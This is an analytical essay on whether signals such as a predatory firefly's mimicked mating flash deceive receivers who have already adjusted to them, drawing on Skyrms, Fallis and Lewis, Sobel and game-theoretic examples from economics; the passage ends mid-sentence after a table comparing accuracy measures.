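# Are receivers who already discount a signal deceived by it?

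## Signals, receivers and the firefly that imitates a mate

Deceptive signalling is communication in which a sender benefits by misleading a receiver. People do it with words, and biologists report it in many other animals. For example, a low-ranking capuchin monkey gives the alarm call for a predator when there is none, a dominant monkey jumps off the feeding platform, and the caller grabs the bananas. Philosophers of biology and game theorists want a definition of deception that covers such cases without settling what monkeys, let alone insects, intend or believe. Many of them define it by how a signal changes the probabilities of different possibilities from the receiver's standpoint. A deceptive signal changes those probabilities in the wrong direction.

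This approach runs into trouble when honest and dishonest senders use the same signal. The philosophers Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, give the example of a bazaar vendor who says a watch is a genuine Rolex. Sellers of real watches say the same, and a buyer with enough experience of bazaars will expect roughly the right share of fakes. Does the seller of a fake still deceive that buyer? Most of the published debate on this question is about a firefly.

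### The fireflies

Male *Photinus* fireflies fly at night, flashing in a pattern specific to their species. A perched female answers with a flash after a characteristic delay, and the male approaches her. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, eat other fireflies. Naturalists discovered this when they kept a mixed catch in one container overnight and usually found one *Photuris* female in the morning, along with the remains of the others. One of these naturalists, Barber, had also seen perched *Photuris* females answer courting *Photinus* males, and wondered in print whether they did it to get a meal.

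In *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965), the entomologist James Lloyd describes searching for *Photinus* females by imitating the males' flashes with a pocket flashlight. Five times, a *Photuris* female replied. In Virginia, one replied 5.5 seconds after his flash, the delay of *Photinus ignitus* females at that temperature. In Illinois, another replied after 2.2 seconds, the delay for *Photinus pyralis*. In Florida, he watched a *Photuris* female for half an hour while she answered twelve passing *Photinus* males, all of which came at least part of the way toward her. The last one landed about seven centimetres from her. A few flashes later, Lloyd turned on his light and found her clasping the male and chewing on the shield behind his head.

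Female *Photuris* usually begin to hunt after they have mated, and the males do not hunt. In *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi*, Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues (2022) shut single *Photuris* in a container overnight, each with a *Photinus* male. Of 16 females, 15 attacked the male and 13 ate him, while none of the ten *Photuris* males did either. Besides calories, the prey provides steroids that *Photuris* cannot make and that protect the female and her eggs from predators.

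Most hunts by *Photuris* females in the wild fail. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of these females in a forest in central Mexico, nine of which ended in a capture. It also cites Lloyd's capture rates for four prey species elsewhere, which range from 4% to 54%. The males' wariness may explain some of the failures.

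### The sender-receiver game

The standard model of such exchanges is the sender-receiver game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 and Brian Skyrms later extended to evolution and learning. As Skyrms (2008) describes it in *Signals*, chance determines the state of the world, the sender observes that state and sends a signal, and the receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. Each then gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act. In Lewis's original version, the two have the same interests because each state has one right act, and both gain if the receiver picks it. Skyrms and Barrett give the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where he plans to meet her. Both are better off if he brings an umbrella when it is raining there and not otherwise.

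A strategy is a complete plan for playing either the sender or the receiver. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez writes strategies as tables of probabilities. The sender's table gives the chance of each signal in each state, and the receiver's gives the chance of each act after each signal.

The smallest case has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, with a payoff of 1 to both players for the right act and 0 otherwise. If the sender uses signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2, she is *separating* the states, and a receiver who matches his act to the signal gets 1 every time. Swapping the two signals in both strategies leaves the payoffs unchanged, which is why Skyrms holds that signals in this model have no built-in meaning and get any meaning they have from how the players use them.

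The sender might instead send signal 1 whatever the state, which is called *pooling*. The receiver then learns nothing, and can do no better than choose one act and be right half the time. Both arrangements are *equilibria*, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. (Under pooling, a sender who starts to discriminate gains nothing as long as the receiver ignores her signals.) There are also mixtures of the two, and the firefly case is one. With three states, a sender may use one signal in two of them and another in the third, so that the first signal rules out one state but doesn't show which of the other two holds.

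None of this requires a mind. Skyrms models the spread of strategies with the replicator dynamics, in which the share p(A) of a population playing strategy A changes at the rate p(A) × [U(A) − U], where U(A) is the average payoff to A and U is the average payoff in the whole population. Strategies that do better than average become more common, through differential reproduction or imitation. Simple trial-and-error learning can have a similar effect. In the fifth chapter of *Signals*, Skyrms reports that when interests coincide and the states are equally likely, every equilibrium other than perfect signalling is unstable under this process, so pooling does not survive.

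Selection or learning can therefore lead a receiver to the best response to what senders actually do, even if the receiver understands nothing about them. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis use such receivers in their examples in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, and remark that it is as if the receiver knew the sender's strategy. An *adjusted receiver* is one whose response is the best one to the sender's actual strategy, including its deceptive uses.

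What such a receiver should expect after a signal follows from Bayes' rule:

P(state given signal) = P(signal given state) × P(state) ÷ P(signal)

A state's probability before the signal is its *prior*, and its probability after the signal is its *posterior*. The divisor, P(signal), is how often the signal occurs across all states. For the fireflies, it matters that a signal equally likely in two states cannot change the odds between them, though it can change the odds of both against other states.

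### Defining deception without intention

The traditional philosophical definition of deception is intentionally causing a false belief. Biologists mostly leave out both the intention and the belief. Searcy and Nowicki (2005) justify this in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* by arguing that mental states are very hard to measure in animals and largely irrelevant to the study of natural selection, since a false alarm should harm the receiver equally whether or not the caller intended anything by it.

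By their own definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. They require a benefit, understood as an increase in the signaller's fitness, in order to exclude mistakes. A bird that calls because it takes a shadow for a hawk has made an error, while one that calls and then eats the food its neighbours have abandoned has deceived them. Biologists call this *functional deception* because the behaviour has the effects of deception, whatever mental state, if any, lies behind it.

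This definition still depends on knowing what Y means. Searcy and Nowicki infer that from what usually accompanies the signal and from how receivers respond to it. Skyrms tried to manage with less. The definition in the finished book of 2010, which Fallis and Lewis quote in full, uses only probabilities and payoffs, and it has two stages:

- A signal is *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the state in which it is sent, or if it raises the probability of some other state.
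- Misinformation is *deception* if the sender sends it systematically and benefits from it at the receiver's expense.

Fallis and Lewis explain that Skyrms decides who has benefited and who has lost by comparing what each player gets with what each would have got if the receiver had known the true state for certain. The second stage plays the role of intention in the traditional definition. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, then something (selection, say) sustains the signal, and it is no accident that receivers are misled.

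The "or" in the first stage matters only when there are three or more states. With two states, lowering the probability of the true state always raises that of the false one, because the probabilities sum to one. With three or more, a signal can raise the probabilities of both the true state and a false state by lowering that of a third.

### Before and after the males adjust

Zack Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, assigns probabilities to the firefly case. A male comes to a new patch of forest, which contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. Davis leaves out the exchange of flashes and has a mate announce herself. (Skyrms and Barrett's version has four states because it includes females of either kind that are present but not interested. They do not flash, so to a male waiting for a flash they are much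 like an empty patch.) Suppose that every mate flashes and that, once the mimicry has spread, every predator does too.

| What the patch contains | Before any flash | After a flash, if only mates flash | After a flash, if mates and predators flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

At first only mates flash, so a flash rules out both of the other states and the male can be certain of a mate. Then a mutant predator flashes the same way. Males still respond as their ancestors did, so her flash lowers the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0 although a predator is present, and raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 1 although there is none. Either change is enough to make the flash misinformation by Skyrms's test. The predator also gets a meal that she would have missed had the male known what she was, and he dies. The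 flashing is systematic, or soon will be, because it feeds her and so helps to spread any genes that dispose her to flash. Nobody in this literature disputes that the first mimic deceives.

Now suppose the males adjust to the predators' flashes. Of sixty patches, twenty hold a mate, ten hold a predator, and thirty hold nothing. All the mates and predators flash, so twenty of the thirty flashes come from mates, and the correct posterior after a flash is 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The overall probability of a flash is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and dividing the priors for a mate and a predator by 1/2 doubles them.

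A mate was twice as likely as a predator before the flash, and still is after it. The flash only rules out an empty patch. Skyrms measures the information a signal carries in favour of a state as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the state's posterior to its prior probability. By that measure, the flash now carries exactly one bit in favour of a mate and one bit in favour of a predator. Before the mimicry, it carried about 1.58 bits in favour of a mate. The mimicry also changes what darkness indicates, since ten of the forty dark patches used to contain a predator and every dark patch is now empty.

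A male who already discounts the flash may still do best to approach it. Suppose a mating is worth V to him and death is a loss of C. If predators caught every male they lured, approaching would be worthwhile on average as long as C was less than twice V. But Maquitico and colleagues (2022) cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 15% of hunting attempts succeeded. If one lured male in ten dies, approaching is worthwhile as long as C is less than twenty times V. Real mates therefore keep the signal worth answering, and predators can feed on some of the males that answer it. Skyrms and Barrett describe the outcome as an equilibrium in which honest and dishonest encounters occur in whatever proportions will sustain it.

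When one such male flies towards a predator, her flash has raised the probability of the true state, a predator, from 1/6 to 1/3. It has also raised the probability of a false state, a mate, from 1/3 to 2/3, which is enough to make the flash misinformation under Skyrms's definition. Skyrms saw that the flash does not change the ratio of mates to predators, but still counted the firefly as a deceiver. The predator sends the same flash as the first mimic did and gets the same meal from it. But this male correctly expects one flash in three to come from a predator. Is he still deceived?

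## The objection: a receiver who has adjusted expects the right thing

Fallis and Lewis argue that a male firefly who has adjusted to the flash is not deceived by it. For him, they say, the flash only rules out the possibility that the patch is empty, and ruling out something false can't take anyone farther from the truth. They agree that the flash seems deceptive and that it misled the first males who met it. They also admit that their conclusion is hard to accept, since Skyrms had offered the firefly as an obvious case of deception.

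The same objection had already come up over Skyrms's claim that universal deception is possible. Immanuel Kant argued that a general practice of lying whenever it benefits the liar would defeat itself. Skyrms replied with equilibria in which every signal is deceptive by his own definition. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, Fallis (2015) objected that these signals leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been but do not mislead her, so Kant would not have called them deception.

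*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes an executive in the book *Moral Mazes* who asked, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" The economist Joel Sobel would say it is. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie only by the statement's accepted meaning and the speaker's beliefs, whereas deception depends on how the listener interprets the statement. A seller whose inflated claims every buyer discounts correctly is therefore lying but deceives nobody. A firefly's flash has no accepted meaning the way a sentence does, so for fireflies the only question is whether the flash deceives.

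### The argument, and what "correct" means in it

In its general form, the objection runs as follows:

1. A signal deceives a receiver only if it misleads him.
2. A signal misleads a receiver only if it leaves his probabilities farther from the truth than they were before it.
3. After any signal, a receiver who has adjusted has correct expectations.
4. A signal that leaves a receiver with correct expectations has not moved his probabilities farther from the truth.
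5. Therefore, no signal deceives a receiver who has adjusted.

Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms had the first two premises in mind, whatever the faults of his formula. The weak point is the word "correct", which can mean at least three things, even though premise 4 sounds obviously true.

Expecting the right thing can mean being *calibrated*, which means that across the occasions when the receiver gets the signal, each state occurs as often as he expects. The adjusted male expects a predator behind one flash in three, and predators do send one flash in three. Sobel calls such beliefs "rational" and reserves "accurate" for beliefs that give the true state a probability of 1. By those definitions, the male's belief about any particular flash is rational but inaccurate.

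Calibration is a property of many occasions taken together, and it allows for large errors on some of them. Suppose it rains on 30% of all days, and on 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Her 70% forecasts are calibrated. But when she says 70% and the day stays dry, a listener who raised his estimate from 30% to 70% is further from the truth than if he had not listened.

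Calibration also depends on which occasions one counts. In the forest of sixty patches, all ten predators and ten of the twenty mates might live in the valley, with the other ten mates on the ridge. A male who expects a predator behind one flash in three is calibrated for the whole forest, but predators make half the flashes in the valley and none on the ridge.

"Correct" can also mean that the receiver's response is the best available to him, given how senders behave. This is a weaker standard than calibration, because many different expectations can lead to the same act. Suppose one in ten lured males dies, and death reduces a male's fitness by five times as much as a mating increases it. Approaching a flash is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mate is above 1/3. The true chance is 2/3, but a male who put it at 95% would behave the same way, so selection on his approaches to this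 flash would not correct his estimate.

A receiver who responds to a signal as well as possible can also end up with a worse result than he would have had without it. Sobel describes such a case in a standard model of biased advice. In a numerical version, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to minimize the squared error of his guess, while the adviser wants his guess to be 0.1 too high. In the most informative equilibrium, she tells him only whether the number is above or below 0.3, and he guesses 0.65 or 0.15 accordingly. If the number is 0.31, he guesses 0.65. Without her advice, he would have guessed 0.5, which is closer.

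This receiver is not deceived "on average", as Sobel puts it. He knows the advice will sometimes lead him to a worse decision, but he can only prevent that by ignoring the adviser, which would raise his average squared error from about 0.03 to about 0.08.

Finally, "correct" can mean that the receiver's probabilities are no farther from the truth on this occasion than they were before the signal. The conclusion needs this sense, because the question was whether a particular predator's flash deceived a particular male. Equilibrium by definition includes the receiver's best response, and economists usually also require calibration, meaning that beliefs follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule, but neither condition guarantees that beliefs are correct in this sense. So if "correct" means calibrated or means the best response, premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false, as the dry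 day shows. If "correct" means no farther from the truth on this occasion, premise 4 is trivially true, but premise 3 needs an argument.

One can avoid the gap by changing the definition of deception. Sobel quotes the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who define deception as inducing and exploiting false beliefs, and hold that such beliefs are incompatible with the usual equilibrium analysis. Sobel explains that they count a belief as false only if it is inconsistent with the prior probabilities and the players' strategies, that is, uncalibrated. Deception in equilibrium is then impossible by definition. But this definition also implies that a poker player who knows exactly how often his opponent bluffs is never deceived by a bluff, even one that makes him fold the better hand.

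Sobel prefers to compare the belief a message induces with the beliefs that the sender's other messages would have induced. On that definition, deception is compatible with equilibrium. Fallis and Lewis also think the two are compatible, although they use a different test. They assume in all their examples that the receiver responds in the best way, and they say that deception should still be possible in poker when a player knows that his opponent is engaged in it. They therefore need a more specific reason to conclude that the firefly's flash isn't deceptive than the fact that the males have adjusted.

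### "I am the kind who sends this signal"

Skyrms himself gave one reason to think the predator's flash does not deceive. Fallis and Lewis quote his remark that one could read the flash as the message "I am the kind who sends this signal." Read that way, the flash would be true whether a mate or a predator sent it, because both are the kind who flash. Skyrms added that it is only a half-truth. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth."

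The retort relies on the ordinary meaning of a half-truth, a statement that is true as far as it goes but leaves a false impression. Someone who tells half the truth has merely left something out. If the adjusted male comes away with a false impression, then Skyrms's choice of word is justified. But on Skyrms's own account, the male learns that the patch isn't empty and learns nothing about which kind of firefly is in it. It is hard to find a false impression there without claiming that the flash means something beyond the probabilities.

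Still, the concession helps the objection less than it seems to. Any signal from any sender would be true if it meant "I am the kind who sends this signal". Even the first mimic's flash would be true, since she was a firefly that sent it, yet everyone agrees that she deceived. This reading therefore does not separate the first mimic from her descendants. Only the change in the males' probabilities could do that.

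### What a calibrated receiver can count on

Those probabilities provide the best support for the objection. If we measure a receiver's accuracy by the logarithm of the probability he gives to the actual state, we can prove that the signals sent in any state cannot, on average, mislead a calibrated receiver about that state.

Let s be the true state and m a signal. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by P(s) gives

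P(s given m) ÷ P(s) = P(m given s) ÷ P(m)

The left-hand side is the factor by which the signal multiplies the probability of the true state. The right-hand side is how often senders use the signal in that state divided by how often they use it overall. The logarithm of either side is the receiver's gain in accuracy, which is negative if the signal has lowered the probability of the true state.

In state s, signal m occurs with probability P(m given s). Weighting the gain from each signal by that probability and adding up over all the signals gives the average gain in state s:

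average gain in s = sum over m of P(m given s) × log [P(m given s) ÷ P(m)]

This sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the signals sent in s from the signals sent overall, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is never negative. The proof uses the fact that the natural logarithm of x is never more than x − 1. The average loss is the same sum with each fraction inverted, so it is at most the sum of P(m) − P(m given s) over the signals used in s. Over those signals, the probabilities P(m given s) add up to 1 and the probabilities P(m) to no more than 1, so the average loss is at most zero. It is exactly zero only if senders use the same mixture of signals in s as they do overall.

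If predators send a signal more often than other senders do, a calibrated receiver treats that signal as evidence of a predator. A predator can avoid giving herself away by sending what everyone else sends, but she can't, on average, make the receiver think a predator is less likely.

If senders always use signal m in state s, P(m given s) is 1. P(m) cannot be greater than 1, so the signal cannot lower the probability of s. This applies to the firefly if every predator flashes. Her flash then doubles the probability of a predator, and there is no other signal from a predator to average it with. Premise 4 is false as a general claim about calibrated receivers, but the objection does not need it for this signal in this state.

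The result is sensitive to the word "always". More generally, a signal lowers the probability of a state if senders use it less often in that state than they do overall. Suppose that mates always flash but only a quarter of predators do. Three eighths of patches then produce a flash, and a calibrated male who sees one lowers his probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/9. If the patch stays dark, he raises it to 1/5. In base-2 logarithms, the average gain in patches with a predator is

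1/4 × log(2/3) + 3/4 × log(6/5) ≈ −0.146 + 0.197 ≈ 0.05 bits

The average is positive, as it has to be, but the males who saw a flash ended up farther from the truth, and they are the ones who fly in. With these priors, the flash lowers the probability of a predator whenever fewer than two in five predators send it. So whether the objection holds for real fireflies depends partly on how often hungry *Photuris* females answer.

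### Which average, and which measure of accuracy

So far the average has covered only the occasions when a particular state holds. Over all occasions, a calibrated receiver's posterior probabilities score at least as well on average as his priors would have, and this result holds for a much wider range of accuracy measures. It holds for any *proper* measure, which is one where probabilities that match the actual frequencies score at least as well on average as any other fixed probabilities. The logarithmic rule is proper, and so is the Brier rule, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth. The result follows because a calibrated receiver's posteriors match the frequencies of the states on the occasions when a given signal occurs. They therefore score at least as well on average as his priors would have for each signal, and so for all the signals together.

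But this average includes the males who flew towards real mates. Signals can do more good than harm across a population even if a predator's flash misled the male who met her, just as the forecaster can have a good record and still be wrong about the dry day. The average for a single state is more relevant, because it covers only encounters with predators.

That average depends on the choice of measure. Under the logarithmic rule, only the probability of the true state counts, and the average is never a loss. Under the Brier rule, the spread of the remaining probability over the false states also counts, and the average in a particular state can be a loss even though the receiver is calibrated. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the two rules, and they don't need to for the firefly numbers used here, because both rules give a gain when every predator flashes. But the averaging result works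 as a general defence of senders only under the logarithmic rule or one that behaves like it.

### Investors who see through the accounts

Economists also have models in which nobody is fooled. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989), managers can raise this year's reported earnings at the expense of next year's, for instance by skimping on customer service or charging more now and losing market share later. Investors can't observe this directly, but they know managers have a reason to do it. In equilibrium, they correctly predict how much earnings are inflated and adjust for it.

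Suppose a firm would naturally earn 100 a year, but each year its managers move 10 of the next year's earnings into the current year, which lowers the next year's earnings by 15. In a typical year, the firm reports 100 + 10 − 15 = 95. Investors add back 5 and arrive at 100, so the scheme fools no one, but it still costs the firm 5 a year.

Managers who care about the share price have a reason to keep doing this even when the market sees through it. Michael Jensen, whom Stein was arguing against, thought they would not. But investors decide how much to correct from what they expect managers to do, and a manager who quietly stops doesn't change that expectation. She still has last year's 15 to pay back, so she reports 85. Investors add their usual 5 and conclude that the firm's natural earnings were 90. If she plans to sell shares this year, she loses by being honest. Managers couldn't all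 settle on honest reports either, because investors would then take reports at face value, which would give each manager a reason to inflate hers.

How far managers go depends on how much they care about today's price. If they sell a share π of their stock at that price, the discount rate is r, and investors give this year's earnings a weight of a in forecasting later ones, managers keep borrowing from next year until the last dollar costs

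(1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πa/r)

dollars to pay back. With a discount rate of 10%, a fifth of the shares for sale and a weight of one half, that comes to $2.75, when anything above $1.10 is a waste. If managers plan to sell nothing, the formula reduces to 1 + r and they don't inflate earnings at all. Stein therefore calls it a fallacy to say that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying."

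The example of Stein's managers supports the objection in one respect. They keep distorting their reports although they deceive nobody, so a persistent incentive to distort a signal does not prove deception. Predators' continued flashing therefore does not show that they still deceive somebody.

In another respect, the comparison makes the male firefly seem better informed than he is. Stein's investors recover exactly what they would have known from undistorted reports, because every firm inflates by the same predictable amount. A buyer who discounts a seller's usual exaggeration is in the same position. The adjusted male has the right odds, but he can't tell which flashes come from predators.

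Limit pricing, the practice of keeping prices low to discourage competitors from entering a market, can produce either situation. Roberts and Milgrom (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, point out that it would be useless against a rational entrant who already knew everything relevant. But if only the established firm knows its own costs, its price can signal them, and limit pricing can arise in equilibrium. Entry may then be less likely, equally likely or more likely than if the entrant had known the costs.

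If firms with different costs charge different prices, an entrant can work out a firm's costs from its price and makes the same decision as if he had known them. But a high-cost firm may charge the same low price as a low-cost one. Suppose half of the established firms have high costs, and an entrant would earn 2 by entering against one of these but lose 3 against a low-cost firm. If both types charge the same price, he would lose 0.5 on average by entering, so he stays out. His expectations are calibrated and his response is the best available, but the high-cost firm has kept out a competitor who would have entered had he known its costs.

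Seeing the price does not change the entrant's probabilities, so by premise 2 the price has not misled him. Under Sobel's definition, however, the firm has deceived him if a higher price would have revealed its costs, because the firm could have brought him closer to the truth by charging that price.

The high-cost firm resembles the predatory firefly more closely than Stein's managers do. The firm profits from looking like a low-cost one, and the predator eats because she looks like a mate, whereas the managers as a group would be better off if nobody inflated earnings and investors knew it. Still, the predator has no more reason to stop than a manager has. Males respond to flashes in general according to how many come from predators, so a single predator who stopped flashing would go hungry without making males any less cautious.

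## Telling misleading from withholding

Once the males have adjusted, the predator's flash is misinformation by Skyrms's test only because it raises the probability of a false state. Fallis and Lewis deny that this is enough to make a signal misleading. They argue mainly from a three-state game that Skyrms offered as an example of deception.

### Skyrms's three-state game

Fallis and Lewis add a story to the game. The senders are females of an imaginary species, and the receivers are males. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, each with probability 1/3. The male chooses whether they mate on dry land, in the water or on the beach. In each cell below, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

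| | Dry land (act 1) | Water (act 2) | Beach (act 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial (state 1) | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious (state 2) | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic (state 3) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

An aquatic female can mate only in the water, which suits both her and the male. The male's interests differ from those of terrestrial and amphibious females. He does slightly better taking a terrestrial female to dry land and an amphibious one to the water, but both kinds of female do far better on the beach.

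These two kinds of female therefore gain by sharing a signal. Suppose they both send signal 1, while aquatic females send signal 2. After signal 1, the male assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two kinds and 0 to aquatic females. Dry land or water would bring him 5 on average and the beach brings him 8, so he chooses the beach. After signal 2, he chooses the water. Fallis and Lewis call this pair of strategies System 1.1. It is an equilibrium, since the male is responding as well as he can and every female already gets 10, the highest payoff in the game.

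Skyrms counts signal 1 as deceptive. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability of the false state, that she is terrestrial, rises from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if the male had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. The same is true when a terrestrial female sends it, except that the false state is then that she is amphibious.

Yet the male does better with these signals than with none. Without them, he would always choose the water and average about 6.7 instead of about 8.7. He loses only in comparison with a male who always knows the truth and would average 10.

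### The empty cup

Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You turn over the third cup and find nothing. Your probabilities go from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, just as the male's do after signal 1. If the ball is under the second cup, the probability of a false state (that the ball is under the first cup) has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so the empty cup counts as misinformation by Skyrms's test. But you have only learned, correctly, that the ball is not under the third cup. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the empty cup does not mislead you, and that signal 1 therefore does not mislead the male.

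The problem is general. Probabilities sum to one, so ruling out a false state must raise the probability of some others. If more than one state remains, at least one state whose probability rises is false. Under Skyrms's test, any signal that rules out a false state therefore carries misinformation, unless it leaves only the true state.

The test also gives strange results when evidence arrives in stages. Suppose state 1 is true, and someone's probabilities change as follows:

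| | State 1 (true) | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After one piece of evidence | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| After another | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first piece of evidence raises the probability of state 2 and the second raises that of state 3, so both are misinformation by Skyrms's test. Together, though, they raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both false states, which is an improvement even by the same test. Fallis and Lewis grant that two pieces of evidence can each be misleading alone but helpful together. Usually this happens because the second does not mislead someone who already has the first. Here, the second is misinformation by Skyrms's test even for someone who already has the first.

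Skyrms has a partial defence, because he calls misinformation deception only if the sender profits from it at the receiver's expense, and nobody profits from the empty cup. But if the first stage of his definition doesn't pick out misleading signals, only the profit condition can separate deceiving from withholding. Suppose a man selling a boat built in 2015 truthfully tells a buyer that it was built in 2015 or 2016, and gets a better price because the buyer can't tell which. Skyrms's definition would count him as a deceiver, although he has only been vague.

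Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, discuss the same equilibrium and call it "strategic withholding of information". They point out that a signal used for more than one state raises the probability of a false state even when sender and receiver have identical payoffs. One of their examples has three states but only two signals, so the sender has to use one signal for two states. Both players are doing as well as they can, but the shared signal still fits Skyrms's description of misinformation.

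They also look at how the male responds to signal 1 in the mating game. He chooses an act that suits both of the remaining states reasonably well, and never one that suits only a state that doesn't hold. His payoff is always 8 or 10, which is more than the 6.7 he could average without signals.

For contrast, Fallis and Lewis describe a case that they do count as deception. Females want to mate only with high-quality males, who always give a costly display, but some low-quality males give it too. With their numbers, the display raises the probability that a male is high-quality from 1/4 to 1/2. When a low-quality male displays, the probability of the truth, that he is low-quality, therefore falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and a female who accepts him gets a mate she would have refused. There are only two states, so any measure of accuracy will show a loss.

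The firefly falls between these two cases. The predator's flash raises the probability of the truth, as signal 1 does, but the male firefly has no equivalent of the beach. Approaching suits a mate and is about the worst thing he could do with a predator. If she catches him, he does much worse than if he had ignored all flashes. So the male's acts and payoffs in the mating game, as Shea and colleagues describe them, give no reason to call the predator's flash withholding, and only the probabilities could support that verdict.

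### Universal deception

The empty cup also undermines Skyrms's reply to Kant. Other philosophers had already noted that the idea of universal deception is not logically contradictory. Skyrms wanted to show that it could also be an equilibrium. System 1.1 is not an example, because an aquatic female's signal reveals exactly what she is. He therefore modified the game so that every signal rules out some false states but not all of them.

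The simplest pattern of this kind has four equally likely states, grouped in two pairs, with one signal for each pair. Whatever the state, the signal raises the probability of one false state from 1/4 to 1/2. With suitable payoffs, the sender benefits every time, so every signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. But every signal also doubles the probability of the true state and rules out two false ones. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* objects on these grounds that the signals do not mislead the receiver.

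If deception requires a loss of accuracy, no modification of the game can make deception of calibrated receivers universal. If every signal in every state moved a calibrated receiver farther from the truth, he would lose accuracy on average, which cannot happen under a proper measure of accuracy. This argument differs from Kant's, and it still allows a great deal of deception.

Skyrms's claim that universal deception is possible can hold only under a definition of deception that does not require a loss of accuracy. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* attributes such a definition to the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, and concludes that, in their sense, Skyrms did show that universal deception is possible.

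### Keeping someone in the dark

Chisholm and Feehan held in 1977 that preventing someone from becoming better informed is enough to deceive them. The biologist Marc Hauser has taken a similar position. The philosopher Thomas Carson calls this "keeping someone in the dark" and James Mahon calls it "keeping that person ignorant", and neither counts it as deception. Fallis and Lewis agree with Carson and Mahon, and they think most philosophers do too, including Kant and Skyrms himself.

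Writers disagree about whether withholding information can be lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) reports that some count it as lying if the aim is to deceive. On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. *Shedding light on keeping people in the dark* defines a separate concept, keeping someone in the dark, as intentionally causing them not to have a true belief about something. The paper extends this definition to degrees of belief, but because it requires intention, it doesn't apply to fireflies.

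One argument for the broad definition is that withholding can harm the victim as much as misleading does. A car dealer who hides a letter recalling your brakes may harm you as much as one who tells you there was no recall. Biologists who ignore intention because it doesn't affect the receiver's loss could ignore the difference between misleading and withholding for the same reason.

One problem with the broad definition is that it counts many people as deceivers when they merely withhold information, such as a poker player who keeps a straight face or a bidder who doesn't reveal her limit. The definition also needs a standard of comparison, because a receiver could have been better informed only if the sender had acted differently, and it isn't clear what else the predatory firefly could do.

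If every predator flashes, her only alternative is to stay dark. Every dark patch is then empty, so a male who saw no flash would assign a predator a probability of zero. After her flash, he assigns it 1/3. If she stayed dark, he would be safer, but his belief about what was there would be less accurate. A new kind of flash wouldn't inform him either because, as Fallis and Lewis note, a signal has no meaning outside a strategy for using it. She therefore withholds information from him only by comparison with a forest where predators in general flash differently from mates, which no single predator can bring about. She counts as a deceiver under the broad definition only if the comparison is between whole practices of signalling, and not just between the signals available to her that night.

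Fallis and Lewis assume that anyone who accepts the broad definition will count her as one. Accepting that definition is one of two ways they consider to avoid their conclusion about the firefly. The other is to say that a signal can mislead without reducing accuracy, but then the empty cup misleads too. In 2019 they accepted neither and called the predator sneaky but not deceptive. (They changed their minds in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, 2021.) They did find deception in another equilibrium of the three-state game, where terrestrial and amphibious females usually send different signals but sometimes swap them. But they rejected an example by Justin Bruner for the same reason as the firefly. Bruner argues in *Disclosure and Information Transfer in Signaling Games* that deception is possible at equilibrium even when nobody can fake a signal.

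### Where accuracy measures disagree

All of this depends on the claim that ruling out a false state can't take a receiver farther from the truth. Fallis and Lewis say that every measure of accuracy in the literature gives this result for the three cups, and that nothing in their paper depends on which measure is correct. They are right about the cups, where the logarithmic penalty (minus the base-2 logarithm of the true state's probability) falls from 1.58 to 1 and the Brier penalty (the sum of the squared errors) falls from 0.667 to 0.5. In the forest of sixty patches, the Brier penalty for a male who meets a predator also falls, from 1.056 to 0.889.

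But other forests give other results. Suppose that of seventy patches, thirty hold a mate, ten hold a predator and thirty hold nothing. All the mates and predators flash, so ten flashes in forty come from predators. This is what happens to the probabilities of an adjusted male when the flash comes from a predator:

| | Before the flash | After the flash |
|---|---|---|
| Mate | 3/7 | 3/4 |
| Predator (true) | 1/7 | 1/4 |
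| Nothing | 3/7 | 0 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 2.81 | 2.00 |
| Brier penalty | 1.102 | 1.125 |

The flash has again ruled out a false state and left the ratio of mates to predators alone. By the logarithmic rule, the male is closer to the truth. By the Brier rule he is slightly farther from it:

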